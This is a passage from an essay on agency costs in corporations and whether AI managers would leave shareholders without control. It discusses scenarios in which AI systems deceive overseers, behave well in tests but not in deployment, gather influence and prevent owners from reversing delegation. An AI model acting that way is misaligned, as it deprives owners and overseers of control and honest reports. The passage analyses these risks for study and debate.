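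Part of the answer is that the managers were people who could own shares, and companies came to pay them largely in shares and options. Ma and Shleifer give the example of a chief executive whose whole wealth is a 5 percent stake in a company worth $1 billion. A worthless $100 million project would cost him $5 million, a tenth of his wealth, so he would have to want it very badly. An AI manager has no wealth to lose. Its developers might instead train it to care about shareholders directly, which would be better than a bonus if it worked, but the owners would then be relying on the training instead of the manager's self-interest.

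Death and retirement also end the control of managers whom shareholders cannot remove. Demsetz and Lehn mention three companies whose share prices jumped after their dominant owner-managers died, by 25 percent at Disney, 42 percent at Gulf and Western and 22 percent at Chock Full O'Nuts. Investors had associated the earlier low prices with the men's personal policies, such as Walt Disney's refusal to release many of his films to television. An AI manager does not have to leave, and its successor may be a newer version that behaves the same way.

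Courts and directors' duties of loyalty and care would remain. But Ma and Shleifer argue that the law is mainly a remedy for self-dealing, and that needless expansion calls for other remedies, such as incentive pay, debt and takeovers. The legal protection most likely to survive is therefore aimed at self-dealing, which may be the fault an AI manager has the least reason to commit.

Large shareholders in an AI-run firm would also keep their votes, and one like Rockefeller could still write to the others. But Rockefeller had known for years how the company worked, and he could find another chairman. A large shareholder in an AI-run firm would need comparable knowledge of the firm and a way to replace the AI agents running it. Many shares have also since passed to big funds that invest for other people, and these funds may not care as much as Rockefeller did.

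The last restraint on managers is the need for new money. Managers who want to sell more shares or borrow have to convince investors and lenders that they will be treated decently. Berle and Means doubted that this was enough, but putting an AI in charge would not weaken the restraint, and an AI manager seeking growth might need outside money more often than a cautious human executive does. The restraint does little to protect the shareholders of a mature manufacturer that pays for new plants out of earnings.

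## Agency costs and how large they have been

Shareholders in American companies have mostly earned decent returns, but they might have earned more if managers had always put them first. Agency costs are this shortfall plus whatever people spend to reduce it. Economists have measured these costs in companies run by people, and the measurements give a baseline for judging AI managers.

### Twenty cents on the dollar

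Jensen and Meckling begin with a man who owns all of a firm and runs it himself. He spends some of its money on things he enjoys, such as thicker carpets, a bigger computer than he needs, or supplies from his friends' businesses. Every dollar comes out of his own wealth, so he stops when another dollar spent this way would be worth less than a dollar to him.

If an owner-manager sells some of his shares and keeps running the firm, the other shareholders pay for part of what he spends on his own comfort. In Jensen and Meckling's example, he keeps 95 percent of the shares, so each dollar he spends this way costs him 95 cents. By the same reasoning, a manager with 20 percent bears only 20 cents of each dollar, so he keeps spending until the last dollar brings him 20 cents' worth of enjoyment.

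Agency costs have three parts. The principal spends money on monitoring, which in Jensen and Meckling's usage includes budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as well as observing the agent. The agent may spend money on bonding, which means guaranteeing its good behaviour, for instance by paying for an outside audit. The residual loss is what the principal still loses because some of the agent's decisions differ from those that would be best for the principal.

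Jensen and Meckling thought that lost effort was probably the most important problem, ahead of the spending on carpets and computers that they used to illustrate their model. A manager with a small stake has less reason to search for profitable new ventures, and may avoid a good one because learning a new technology is too much trouble.

### Who pays when buyers see it coming

Suppose a founder's firm would be worth $10 million if he kept spending as a sole owner would. He sells 80 percent of it, then spends an extra $1 million on comforts, which reduces its value to $9 million. Buyers who didn't expect this would pay $8 million for shares that were soon worth $7.2 million. If they expected it, they would pay only $7.2 million. The founder would then have that money plus remaining shares worth $1.8 million, for a total of $9 million, so he would bear the whole $1 million loss in the firm's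 value.

The founder therefore has a reason to agree to restraints before he sells. Suppose the buyers spend $70,000 on audits, and limits on his authority cost the firm $30,000 in missed opportunities. Together, these restraints hold his extra comforts to $300,000. Agency costs would fall from $1 million to $400,000, made up of $70,000 in monitoring, $30,000 in bonding and $300,000 in residual loss, and the firm would be worth $9.6 million. The founder would be $600,000 richer, and would agree to the limits if the comforts he gave up were worth less to him than that. He would bear the cost of the audits even if the buyers paid the auditor, because they would deduct it from the price.

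Jensen and Meckling conclude that agency costs do not by themselves show that an arrangement is wasteful. The founder sells shares because he has better uses for the money, and the arrangement should be compared with alternatives that people could actually adopt. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025) describes a related idea as central to his work: conflicts of interest are more costly in some forms of organisation than in others, so different activities end up in different forms. By this standard, an AI manager that is not perfectly loyal is still worth using if it costs owners less than the human manager they would otherwise hire, which may be true in some businesses and not in others.

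### Pay, performance and luck

Most chief executives of large companies own far less than 20 percent of the shares. In theory, pay and the risk of dismissal could make up for this. Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, estimated that the combined effects of pay, options, shareholdings and dismissal changed a chief executive's wealth by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. An executive who wasted a dollar of shareholders' money therefore lost about a third of a cent. In a companion article, *CEO Incentives* (1990), they reported that chief executives' total pay varied no more than the pay of hourly and salaried employees. They suspected that political pressure had kept companies from rewarding success more generously.

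At that rate, executives had more reason to avoid large losses than small ones. A $100,000 indulgence would have cost the executive $325, which is hardly a deterrent, but a blunder that cost shareholders $1 billion would have cost the executive $3.25 million.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, asked whether shareholders really set executives' pay. If shareholders set pay to encourage effort, they should not reward gains that the executive plainly did not cause, because doing so makes pay riskier without improving anyone's behaviour. The oil industry offers a good test because events that no American executive caused, such as Saudi Arabia's decision to raise production in the mid-1980s, changed every company's profits.

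Bertrand and Mullainathan used data on the 51 largest American oil companies from 1977 to 1994. They estimated the part of each company's performance that the oil price could predict, and then how the chief executive's pay responded to that part alone. When shareholders' wealth rose by 1 percent, pay generally rose by 0.38 percent. When the oil price caused the rise, pay rose by 0.35 percent, so companies made almost no adjustment for luck. They found much the same among 792 large companies between 1984 and 1991, using exchange rates and industry averages as the sources of luck.

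Bertrand and Mullainathan infer that at least some executives had gained control of their own pay and took more when contented shareholders were less likely to notice. Average executive pay in the oil industry rose whenever the oil price did but did not always fall with it. Better oversight also reduced pay for luck, by between 23 and 33 percent for each additional large shareholder on the board. Employers may have to raise pay during a boom because good oil executives are then worth more to rival companies. However, the effect of large shareholders is hard to explain if companies were only matching the market.

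Average total pay in the larger sample was about $1.6 million a year, so paying it to an executive who deserved none of it would barely have reduced the value of a big corporation. The result is more worrying as evidence about control, because pay is one of the few decisions that boards make themselves.

### Small firms and company jets

A firm has no agency costs when its manager owns every share, which is rare among public companies but happens among small ones. *Agency Costs and Ownership Structure* (Ang, Cole and Lin, 2000) compared 1,708 small American corporations, some run by an owner and some by a hired outsider. It measured agency costs by operating expenses relative to sales and by sales relative to assets. These costs were significantly higher under outsiders and fell as the manager's own stake rose.

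These ratios are crude, since a firm may have high expenses because it gives good service. Another analysis of the Federal Reserve's 1993 survey of small businesses found no significant difference on either ratio between firms run by owners and firms run by outsiders. Singh and Davidson's *Agency costs, ownership structure and corporate governance mechanisms* extended the comparison to large companies and found that those whose managers owned more got more sales from their assets but did not have significantly lower discretionary expenses. Owners can also impose costs on each other. *Vertical and Horizontal Agency Problems in Private Firms* (2021), which covers more than 42,000 British firms, finds that unequal ownership adds to agency costs and that a second large shareholder reduces them.

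*Flights of Fancy* (Yermack, 2004) studied perks directly, using chief executives' personal trips on company planes at 237 large American companies from 1993 to 2002. One example is the food and tobacco company RJR Nabisco, which once had ten aircraft and 36 pilots and flew a family pet on a company plane. Shareholders of companies that disclosed personal flights went on to earn over 4 percent a year less than market benchmarks. Share prices fell by an average of 1.1 percent around the first disclosure.

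The flights alone cannot explain a 4 percent gap, which is about $320 million a year for the median company in the sample, worth close to $8 billion. Yermack suggests that executives who take perks may also tolerate excessive costs elsewhere, and he found some evidence for this. The perks could equally be a symptom of a weak board. His results did not support Jensen and Meckling's prediction that perks shrink as the manager's stake grows. Membership of a distant golf club predicted perks much better than the size of the stake did. This may be because the median chief executive held only about 0.4 percent of the company, so nearly all of them flew mostly at other shareholders' expense, and their use of the perk depended on their tastes.

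Company planes also have uses. Marginal Revolution's *Are corporate jets a waste of money?* (2017) quotes research finding that business flights improved performance, particularly where executives needed information about distant plants that was hard to send. An owner who banned every apparent luxury would probably ban some useful spending too.

### Estimates of the total

Jets and bonuses are only part of agency costs, and economists' estimates of the total vary widely. *Measuring Agency Costs over the Business Cycle* uses a model in which managers take part of the firm's income for themselves and decide when to invest. Nearly all the damage comes from the worse half of firms, whose managers take 0.8 percent of net income on average. This lowers the total value of firms by 1.7 percent, presumably because those managers also invest badly.

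*Firm Value and Managerial Incentives* (2000) gives a much higher estimate. It compares each company's market value, relative to its assets, with the best that a similar company could achieve. The average company fell short by about 16 percent, or $1,432 million. Honest mistakes can also leave a company below its potential, so this figure probably overstates the cost of disloyalty and neglect.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, give a more recent estimate, which covers both detected and undetected fraud. They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which brought extra scrutiny to all of the firm's former clients. Assuming fraud had been about as common among those clients as elsewhere, they used the additional cases to estimate how much normally goes undetected. They conclude that only a third of frauds are detected in normal times and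 that about 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in any year. They put the cost at 1.6 percent of the value of shares each year, or $830 billion in 2021.

That figure is close to the 1.7 percent above, but it represents a much larger loss because it recurs every year. If investors wanted a 7 percent return and expected to lose 1.6 percent to fraud every year, share prices would be roughly a fifth lower than without fraud. Some frauds also benefit existing shareholders at the expense of new ones, so the loss is not purely a cost of delegation. Overall, the evidence supports only the loose conclusion that agency costs are noticeable and usually take a modest fraction of a company's value.

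Typical agency costs don't reflect the rare, very large losses. *Fraud Power Laws* describes fraud sizes as heavy-tailed, meaning that a few frauds are vastly bigger than the rest, and mentions Enron and WorldCom among the scandals that keep recurring despite reforms. Enron's shareholders lost nearly all their investment. Such a loss would be ruinous for an employee with all her savings in one company, though a pension fund with shares in thousands of companies can absorb it.

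### What takes the place of money and careers

Salaries, shares and the fear of dismissal influence people because people want money and careers. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates this with a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard a miner works. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage the miner does not work hard, and the owner expects to make $1,000. A $100 bonus for a good find is enough to make the miner work hard, and the owner then expects to make about $1,433 after paying it.

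Bonuses can harm a company even when its managers are people. Jensen, Murphy and Wruck argue that managers who adjust reported earnings to meet analysts' forecasts systematically destroy value. *Performance for pay?* reports that companies whose chief executives' pay was in the top tenth, after adjusting for industry and size, earned about 9 percent less than expected over the next three years. The shortfall was larger where incentives made up more of the pay.

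Rauba and colleagues want developers to apply the economics of incentives to AI agents. The theory they draw on gives the principal, here the owner, two tools: rules about which outcomes are possible, and payments that change what the agent gains from each. An AI manager has no use for money, so owners have to rely more on rules, such as spending caps or requirements that a person approve certain decisions. Without such rules, owners would depend on training, instructions and testing.

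In training, developers score a model's behaviour and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Instructions to the agent then specify what the company wants. Testing checks the agent's behaviour, first on trial decisions and later on a sample of real ones.

Testing could work much better on AI managers than on people. A board sees how a chief executive handles each year only once, at whatever the oil price happens to be. The board could run an AI manager through the same simulated year a thousand times at different oil prices, to separate skill from luck far better than the boards in Bertrand and Mullainathan's samples did. But this works only if the agent behaves in tests as it does in the business, and Rauba and colleagues cite evidence that AI agents sometimes deceive the people overseeing them.

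Jensen and Meckling's three parts of agency costs still apply when the agent is an AI. Testing the agent and reading its records are monitoring, a warranty from the vendor is a form of bonding, and losses from bad decisions that get past both are the residual loss.

### Which costs would shrink and which could grow

The cost of managers' lost effort would probably shrink most, because an AI manager does not put off a promising venture when learning about it is tiresome. If Jensen and Meckling were right that lost effort is the biggest conflict between managers and owners, owners could gain a good deal. But a developer who rewarded work for looking finished might still produce a careless agent.

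Replacing a manager with an AI agent would eliminate the jets, the golf trips and the manager's salary. The salary saving would be small for a large company. In Yermack's sample, the median chief executive received $1.6 million a year in salary and bonus, and the median option award was another $1.6 million, together about 0.04 percent of the median company's value. A small firm would save proportionately more. The underperformance that accompanied the jets might persist, because it seems to have come from something else, such as tolerance of waste or weak boards.

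Hidden information would remain a problem and might get worse, for three reasons given by Rauba and colleagues. An agent works from its own store of text, much of which its supervisor never sees. Its behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers that people can read but mostly cannot interpret. Its explanation for a decision may be one it constructed afterwards. Human executives also hide their reasons, but a board at least knows roughly what they are likely to want and can check for signs of it, for example in their expense accounts. Kolt doubts that monitoring, incentives or enforcement will work well on AI agents.

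A wrongly specified goal could cost a company more than any perk. If an AI manager is told to maximise this year's reported profit, it might cut maintenance and research, as executives do to meet a forecast, but in every department at once and without worrying that it will still be in charge when the machines break down. The AI might instead learn to value expansion for its own sake.

The vendor that supplies the AI manager would still respond to financial incentives, so owners could try to write a good contract with the vendor instead. This can go wrong, as it has in property funds. *Debt, Agency and Management Contracts* compares funds with outside advisers to funds that employ their own managers. Shareholders in the funds with outside advisers earned over 7 percent a year less. Most of these advisers earned a percentage of the fund's assets, of the cash its properties produced, or both.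 A vendor that charged by the size of the business would have a similar reason to make it bigger. Charging a share of the profits would avoid this, but a vendor that bore none of the losses would gain from reckless bets. Jensen and Meckling describe this danger in firms that run mostly on borrowed money.

AI managers could also make large losses harder for investors to avoid by diversifying. In Jensen and Meckling's model, buyers of shares sometimes misjudge a manager, but their mistakes are independent across firms and cancel out for anyone who holds shares in many of them. Independence is plausible when a different person runs each firm. If thousands of firms used the same AI model, one flaw in its training could affect them all, and a pension fund could not protect itself by investing in many of them. Competition might not remove the flaw either, because, as Jensen and Meckling point out,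 a firm can survive with high agency costs if its rivals' costs are at least as high.

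## The argument that AI managers would leave owners without control

Agency costs in companies run by people have usually taken a modest share of the owners' wealth. Several writers on AI fear a different loss, in which the owners of AI-run firms keep their shares, and may even grow richer, but can no longer change what the firms do. The part of their argument about owners has four premises and a conclusion.

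1. Firms that let AI make their decisions outcompete firms that keep people in charge.
2. The owners can then no longer follow what their AI managers do, or judge whether it is good for them.
3. The AI managers' aims differ somewhat from the owners' aims.
4. The available checks, such as votes, lawsuits and dismissal, do not correct the difference.
5. So the owners keep their title and lose control.

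Premises 2 to 4 could be true of a single firm. Premise 1 explains why the problem would spread to other firms, since owners who foresaw it would otherwise keep people in charge. The conclusion follows almost by definition, because an owner who cannot get a firm to follow her wishes owns it only in name.

Premise 3 should also cover AI managers whose aims match the owners' only by coincidence, since such a manager would not change its aims if the owners changed theirs.

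### Three versions

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). It contrasts goals that are easy to measure, such as increasing wealth on paper, with the harder goals people actually have, such as increasing their effective control over resources. Trial and error works well on the easy goals because anyone can check the result, and machine learning makes it much more powerful. Christiano expects corporations to become more and more profitable as a result. He also expects that when investors try to use the profits to affect the world, their advisers will manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

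These investors receive their money but lose control later, when they spend it and cannot tell whether they got what they paid for. A pension fund faces less of this risk than a philanthropist, because a retired teacher can tell whether her pension has arrived.

The second half of Christiano's story is about AI systems that seek influence for purposes of their own. Such a system has a reason to do well in training, because systems that do well get used, so training would not weed it out. At first it makes itself useful and looks harmless. It has less reason to keep behaving well once so many systems could fail together that people could not recover. Christiano mentions an automated corporation that runs off with the money.

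Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, put more weight on competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In its main story, software companies sell a "management assistant" that analyses a firm's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff for them. Firms that hold back fall behind firms that close deals faster, and automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities come to trade mainly with one another. Each behaves roughly as if it wanted to maximise production. Their boards cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or appeasing them, and the goods are so cheap that nobody can show a court any harm. Eventually the firms use up resources that people need to live.

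Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with banks that automate to keep up. Each version ends the same way because competitive pressure drives events, no matter who takes a particular step. Critch therefore doubts that correcting or shutting down one company would be enough.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture and government. They think large institutions have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, and that AI would end this need even if no AI system sought power. They describe relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. The absolute kind could happen because AI systems outbid people for land and energy, or because suppliers stop serving customers who account for so little of the economy's spending.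 The conclusion that owners would lose control requires only relative disempowerment, under which a nominal owner could live very well.

### Whether firms would have to let AI decide

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons for premise 1. They expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investments and supplies. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards for human workers, while few such requirements apply to AI labour. Finally, firms that expect AI to take over a skill stop teaching it to people. This last effect matters most to owners because it leaves fewer people who could run the firm if the owners wanted to take it back.

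The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025). He argues that owners will do best by giving an AI their goal and letting it gather resources freely, and that owners who refuse will lose to those who do this. On this account, owners would lose control even if the AI systems did not disobey, misunderstand their instructions or conspire.

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that competition does not require owners to give up the proceeds. An owner could let AI systems make as much money as possible without ever checking in with her, and still collect it. Effective control also doesn't require much checking in. A manufacturer whose board had to approve every purchase would be slow, but an annual decision about how much spare cash to pay out would hardly delay it. Premise 1 is therefore more convincing for daily decisions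 than for the few large ones that shareholders care about most. A firm that pays out cash does have less to invest than a rival that keeps it all, but this disadvantage comes from the owners' decision to take the cash, not from their power to decide.

Christiano similarly asked Critch why a company would maximise production if every system in it were trying to benefit shareholders. Critch replied that an automated chief executive might begin by meeting the board often. The meetings would slow the company down, so the board would tell the chief executive to hold fewer, even if it warned that its decisions would then match the board's wishes less well. Every board would want the others to stop doing this, but none could stop alone without falling behind. Christiano answered that a manager that keeps the board happy while moving away from what the board wants already has the wrong aims. His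 answer seems right. Competition can explain why owners tolerate a manager with the wrong aims, but it can do them much harm only if premise 3 also holds.

### Whether cleverer agents are worse for their principals

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). Hanson accepts that agents earn agency rents when principals cannot see everything they know and do, but expects the rents to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. A principal who gets twice as much from an agent might also lose twice as much to it, but would still be better off.

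According to Hanson, research has found many things that make agency problems worse, including hidden information and actions, noisy results, agents who are hard to replace with similar ones, and agents who can easily coordinate. It has not found that greater intelligence makes them worse, other things being equal. Most models assume agents who reason perfectly, yet they typically produce modest rents. Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs help managing a fortune or a kingdom. He considers it far from obvious that the child does worse as the available advisers become more capable.

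An AI manager could hide more information from owners than a human manager could, and copies of the same model might coordinate easily. But owners can easily replace one copy with another, which should reduce the rents any copy can demand.

Aghion and Tirole's model partly supports Hanson. A better-informed manager benefits the owner if nothing else changes, but doesn't give her more control. Hanson's objection concerns whether principals end up worse off, not whether they lose control, which is the argument's conclusion. For example, the child's fortune could grow every year under brilliant advisers who never do what the child asks.

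Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the research in 2020 and concluded that it offers little evidence for or against Christiano's story. After a long search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they cannot show how often a clever agent would do something the principal had never thought of.

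Hanson objected that they had overstated his claim, which was only that the burden of argument lies with people who think AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied. He argued that anyone can dismiss any economic model by saying its assumptions might be wrong, and that critics who think surprise is so important could build models that include it. It is reasonable to ask those critics to argue first. But if hardly anyone has studied principals who are much less capable than their agents, the absence of alarming results is only weak evidence that such principals are safe.

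Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his story requires enormous rents. He said it does not, because AI systems could earn rents of ordinary size and accumulate them until they had more influence over the future than people did. The harm would come after the delegated work was finished, so a model of that work would not show it.

*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay that Kulveit has recommended to critics, shows how small losses of ownership add up. If 1 percent of the owners' share of the economy passes to AI systems in each round of investment, the owners have half their original share after 69 rounds. If the economy grew by 5 percent a round, they would also be about fourteen times as rich as when they started, so they might not think anything had gone wrong.

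The example assumes that nothing flows back to people, for instance through taxes, and that AI systems can keep what they gain. An AI manager that could not legally own anything could still build up plants, computers and cash inside the firm it ran. The shareholders would legally own these assets, and whether the AI had gained them would depend on whether the shareholders could take them out of the firm.

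### Where different aims would come from

Christiano was unsure how often training would produce a system that seeks influence, but he found it very plausible that this would happen by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would happen almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it. One reason to expect such systems is that influence helps with almost any goal, while few goals match the one the developers intended. However, developers change a system gradually, so it might acquire roughly the right aims before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from the wrong ones.

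Owners could make the problem worse by giving more power to AI systems just because they seem trustworthy. Seeming trustworthy would then be the best way for any system to get power. Honest and dishonest managers would look the same, so owners would need a test that a dishonest manager could not recognize as a test.

Customer demand should help owners keep control. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, despite its title, says there is little direct economic reason to build agents with independent long-term purposes when agents that follow human wishes are more useful. One reader replied that an employee who can pursue long-term goals is worth more than one who cannot, and is also better at staying on task. Both points could be true, since a manufacturer would want an AI manager that can carry out a ten-year plan but will drop it when told to.

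Davidson doubts that moderately wrong aims would last. Developers could set millions of AI researchers, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person, to work on the problem. If those researchers were reasonably well-meaning, each improvement would help with the next. If they were not, they would probably sabotage the work, which is a more dramatic danger than the slow loss of control. Davidson allows that the problem might get harder as AI systems take on more complex work, or that customers might prefer systems that flatter them. A board that chose an AI manager for its reassuring reports would be one such customer.

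The most direct evidence from 2026 is Park's experiment with business dilemmas, which suggests that vendors' training fixes some of a model's priorities before any owner uses it. Premise 3 is therefore almost certainly true in its weak form, that aims differ "somewhat". But the argument needs a difference large enough for owners to want to correct it. The models' fixed priorities leaned towards caution, and nothing in the results suggests a tendency to seek power or growth.

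### Whether the checks would work

Stuart Armstrong, an AI researcher, replied to Hanson that economists mostly study agents who face courts, police and rivals. Politics is a harder test because an agent there may be able to seize the institutions meant to restrain it. Edward V of England was a boy when his protector, the future Richard III, deposed him. Ten-year-old Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him.

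These cases show that Hanson's rich child could lose everything, but not that having cleverer advisers makes this more likely, since advisers and generals have also deposed plenty of adult kings. We would need to know whether child rulers lost power more often than adult rulers to judge whether the gap in ability matters.

A numerical example illustrates Armstrong's point about enforcement. Suppose an owner knows nothing about the available projects. Her manager's favourite project has an 80 percent chance of earning her $100 and otherwise costs her $500. She would lose $20 on average, so she refuses to approve it and loses nothing. If she cannot enforce her refusal, she loses an average of $20 each time the manager finds a project. A manager that always finds one then costs her twice as much on average as a manager that finds one only half the time. So a more capable manager can harm the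 owner, but only if she cannot enforce her refusal.

Carlier and Davidson thought that people would notice if they could not enforce agreements with AI systems, and would stop using the systems. This assumes that they still could stop. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined that people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI employees, by then doing almost everything, could prevent any attempt to go back. A single manufacturer would face a much smaller problem, since it could buy another AI system or hire managers from firms that still employed them. The problem would become serious only if most firms had delegated in the same way and the alternatives had disappeared.

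The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, has a more general reason to expect checks and balances to survive. Any one person has almost no bargaining power against everybody else combined, yet everybody else hardly ever combines to exploit them. AI systems in different countries and companies would also compete with each other. Mowshowitz replies that people can lose influence without anybody combining against them. Competing AI systems could each pursue the goal they were given, and together leave less and less for people to decide. Cowen's observation gives shareholders some reassurance that rivals would not strip them of their property, but less reassurance that they would keep control, because the managers of the Pennsylvania Railroad did not need to conspire with anyone to choose their own directors.

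Owners could use AI systems of their own to watch the managers, though Christiano warns that the watchers might come to seek influence too.

### How shareholders would lose their power

Readers of Kulveit and colleagues' paper objected to its conclusion. They argued that shareholders want returns and can vote, that companies today do roughly what shareholders want, and that people are happy to buy shares in them. If AI made companies more productive, most of the extra income should go to shareholders, who could spend it on art or anything else they liked. These readers asked at which step shareholders would lose this power.

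One of the paper's authors answered that shareholders have less control than the objection implies, because many have little idea what their companies are doing and many chief executives do not understand most of what happens in their own firms. The author was unsure whether AI would make companies easier or harder to oversee, and expected most of the damage to come from competition between firms. An executive can shut down a department that is doing harm, but cannot easily end a harmful practice that every rival follows.

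This answer does not identify the missing step. It shows that shareholders' control is already weak, but the history since Berle and Means suggests that they have mostly done well with weak control. A harmful practice that every firm follows is also a different problem from a firm that ignores its owners, since the owners of a polluting factory may have full control of it and want it to pollute.

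Another co-author suggested that some owners might knowingly accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI takes over. Those who accepted would gain an advantage over those who refused, putting pressure on the others to accept too. A pension fund would probably be slower than most to agree, because it owes money to people who have not yet retired, but it could hold shares in firms whose founders had agreed.

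In the discussion of Davidson's essay, Kulveit answers that formal power can stop being real power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the king's name. Medieval kings had a large say in customs duties and could spend the revenue, while the present king has very little say in either. Kulveit expects AI systems in large institutions to serve the institution rather than whoever is nominally in charge of it. A reader pointed out that English kings did not lose their powers quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne. The American shareholders of the 1920s would be a better precedent for Kulveit's argument, because they lost the choice of directors without violence and often without noticing.

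If a company's shareholders lost control, the most likely reason would be that their votes no longer affected what the firm did. They could still elect new directors, and the directors could still give orders. But if the directors understood the business only through the AI manager's reports, and had nobody else to run it, their orders might change little. The shareholder objection is then a dispute about premises 2 and 4, and anyone who thinks directors could still get honest information and another manager has reason to reject the conclusion.

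Davidson thinks owners could keep control, and that delegating to aligned AI might even strengthen it. Truthful assistants would warn owners who were losing influence. He also doesn't expect AI systems to take over the owners' income. They may earn no wages, and if they did, companies could keep running more copies until wages barely covered the cost of computing. Governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

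Concentrated control would benefit only a few owners. Suppose that a founder holds a tenth of a company's shares but most of its votes, and its AI manager does exactly what the founder wants. The founder then has effective control of the company, so the argument's conclusion is false as a claim about owners in general. CalSTRS, with its small stake, would still have no control. It might even be worse off than under an indifferent AI manager, because the founder has personal uses for the company's money. La Porta and colleagues found the same danger to small shareholders in most of the world.

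### What evidence would settle

All four premises are empirical, though people could test some of them much sooner than others.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Competition | Firms that let owners redirect them lose ground to similar firms that do not | Both kinds of firm do equally well |
| 2. Oversight | Reviewers miss serious faults that researchers have hidden in an AI manager's records | Reviewers find most of the faults at a bearable cost |
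| 3. Aims | The AI manager keeps pursuing the old goal after owners set a new one | It changes course, even when it has no sign that anyone is testing it |
| 4. Checks | New directors or a new AI system leave the firm's conduct unchanged | The firm's conduct changes as the owners intended |

Researchers could test premises 2 and 3 now, in simulated firms. Testing premise 4 requires real companies whose owners have tried to change something, and testing premise 1 requires years of competition between real companies. Claims about longer periods, such as that rents accumulate for decades or that AI systems behave well until they no longer have to, are even harder to test. In Christiano's story, AI systems behave well in the early years, so good behavior today is at most weak evidence against it.

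People who accept the same evidence may therefore still disagree about whether to wait for more. Davidson argues that a gradual loss of control would give people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. Christiano expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and thinks that correcting small failures well might even prevent a larger warning. Whether an owner can safely wait depends largely on whether they could still take back the firm when the evidence arrived. Owners could preserve some means of doing so, such as keeping a few people who know how to run the business, but this would cost money every year and might never prove necessary.

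## Managers who pursue growth for its own sake

In Critch's story about automated firms, the companies keep producing more regardless of what their owners want. Economists have suspected human managers of similar behavior since the 1950s, so we can compare AI managers with a long human record.

Growth usually benefits owners. A firm pursues growth for its own sake if it expands even though the new business earns less than the owners' cost of capital, which is the return they could get elsewhere at a similar risk. It also does so if it reinvests its profits forever even though the owners want to spend them.

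Suppose the manufacturer has $100 million to spare and builds a plant that will earn $5 million a year indefinitely. If its shareholders could earn 8 percent elsewhere, the plant is worth only $62.5 million to them, and they have lost $37.5 million. But the company's sales and profits rise, so its annual report looks good. Endless reinvestment is even harder to recognise, because every new plant may earn a decent return and the shareholders get richer on paper each year, even though they never receive any money.

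### Why human managers might want growth

The economist William Baumol noticed that when he asked managers how business was, they told him about their recent sales. In 1959 he proposed that large companies try to maximise sales revenue, as long as they earn an acceptable profit. He thought managers believed their pay, power and standing depended more on sales than on profit.

Suppose a product costs a company $40 to make. The company can sell 30,000 units at $70 each, and 1,000 more for every dollar it takes off the price.

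| Aim | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | $70 | 30,000 | $2.1 million | $0.9 million |
| Highest revenue, with profit of at least $0.8 million | $60 | 40,000 | $2.4 million | $0.8 million |
| Highest revenue | $50 | 50,000 | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |

Shareholders lose a ninth of what they could have had if the minimum profit is in place, and almost half if it isn't. So in Baumol's theory, the damage depends mostly on how much profit managers think they have to show.

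The economist Robin Marris argued in 1964 that managers want their firm to grow as fast as possible over time. Koutsoyiannis (1975) explains in *Modern Microeconomics* that managers in this model are held back by how much expansion their team can handle and by their wish to keep their jobs. If they invest far more than shareholders would like, the share price falls, and somebody may buy the company cheaply and dismiss them. Suppose a company would be worth $1 billion under managers who put shareholders first, and a takeover would cost the buyer $150 million on top of the market price. The managers could then waste almost $150 million of the company's value on growth without making a bid worthwhile.

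AI managers are easy to copy, so firms run by AI would be less limited by their managers' capacity. Marris's model therefore suggests that these firms would grow faster even if AI managers wanted growth no more than human managers do.

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Jensen (1986) argued that the problem is worst in firms with substantial free cash flow, the cash left after funding every project that earns more than its cost of capital. Shareholders want this cash paid out, but that leaves managers with fewer resources to control and may later force them to ask investors for money and face questions about their plans. Managers also have reasons to spend it on growth, which tends to raise their pay and creates the new posts needed by companies that reward middle managers with promotion. Competitive pressure to be efficient is weakest in unusually profitable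 businesses, which also produce the most free cash flow.

Jensen's remedy was debt. Managers can promise higher dividends and cut them later, whereas lenders who aren't paid their interest can take the company to bankruptcy court. A company can therefore commit to paying out future cash by borrowing now and using the money to buy back shares. This could also work on an AI manager, because it removes the cash without requiring anyone to understand the manager's motives. Debt would do less for a company with many good projects and no cash to spare, and too much of it could bankrupt a sound business.

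### The oil industry

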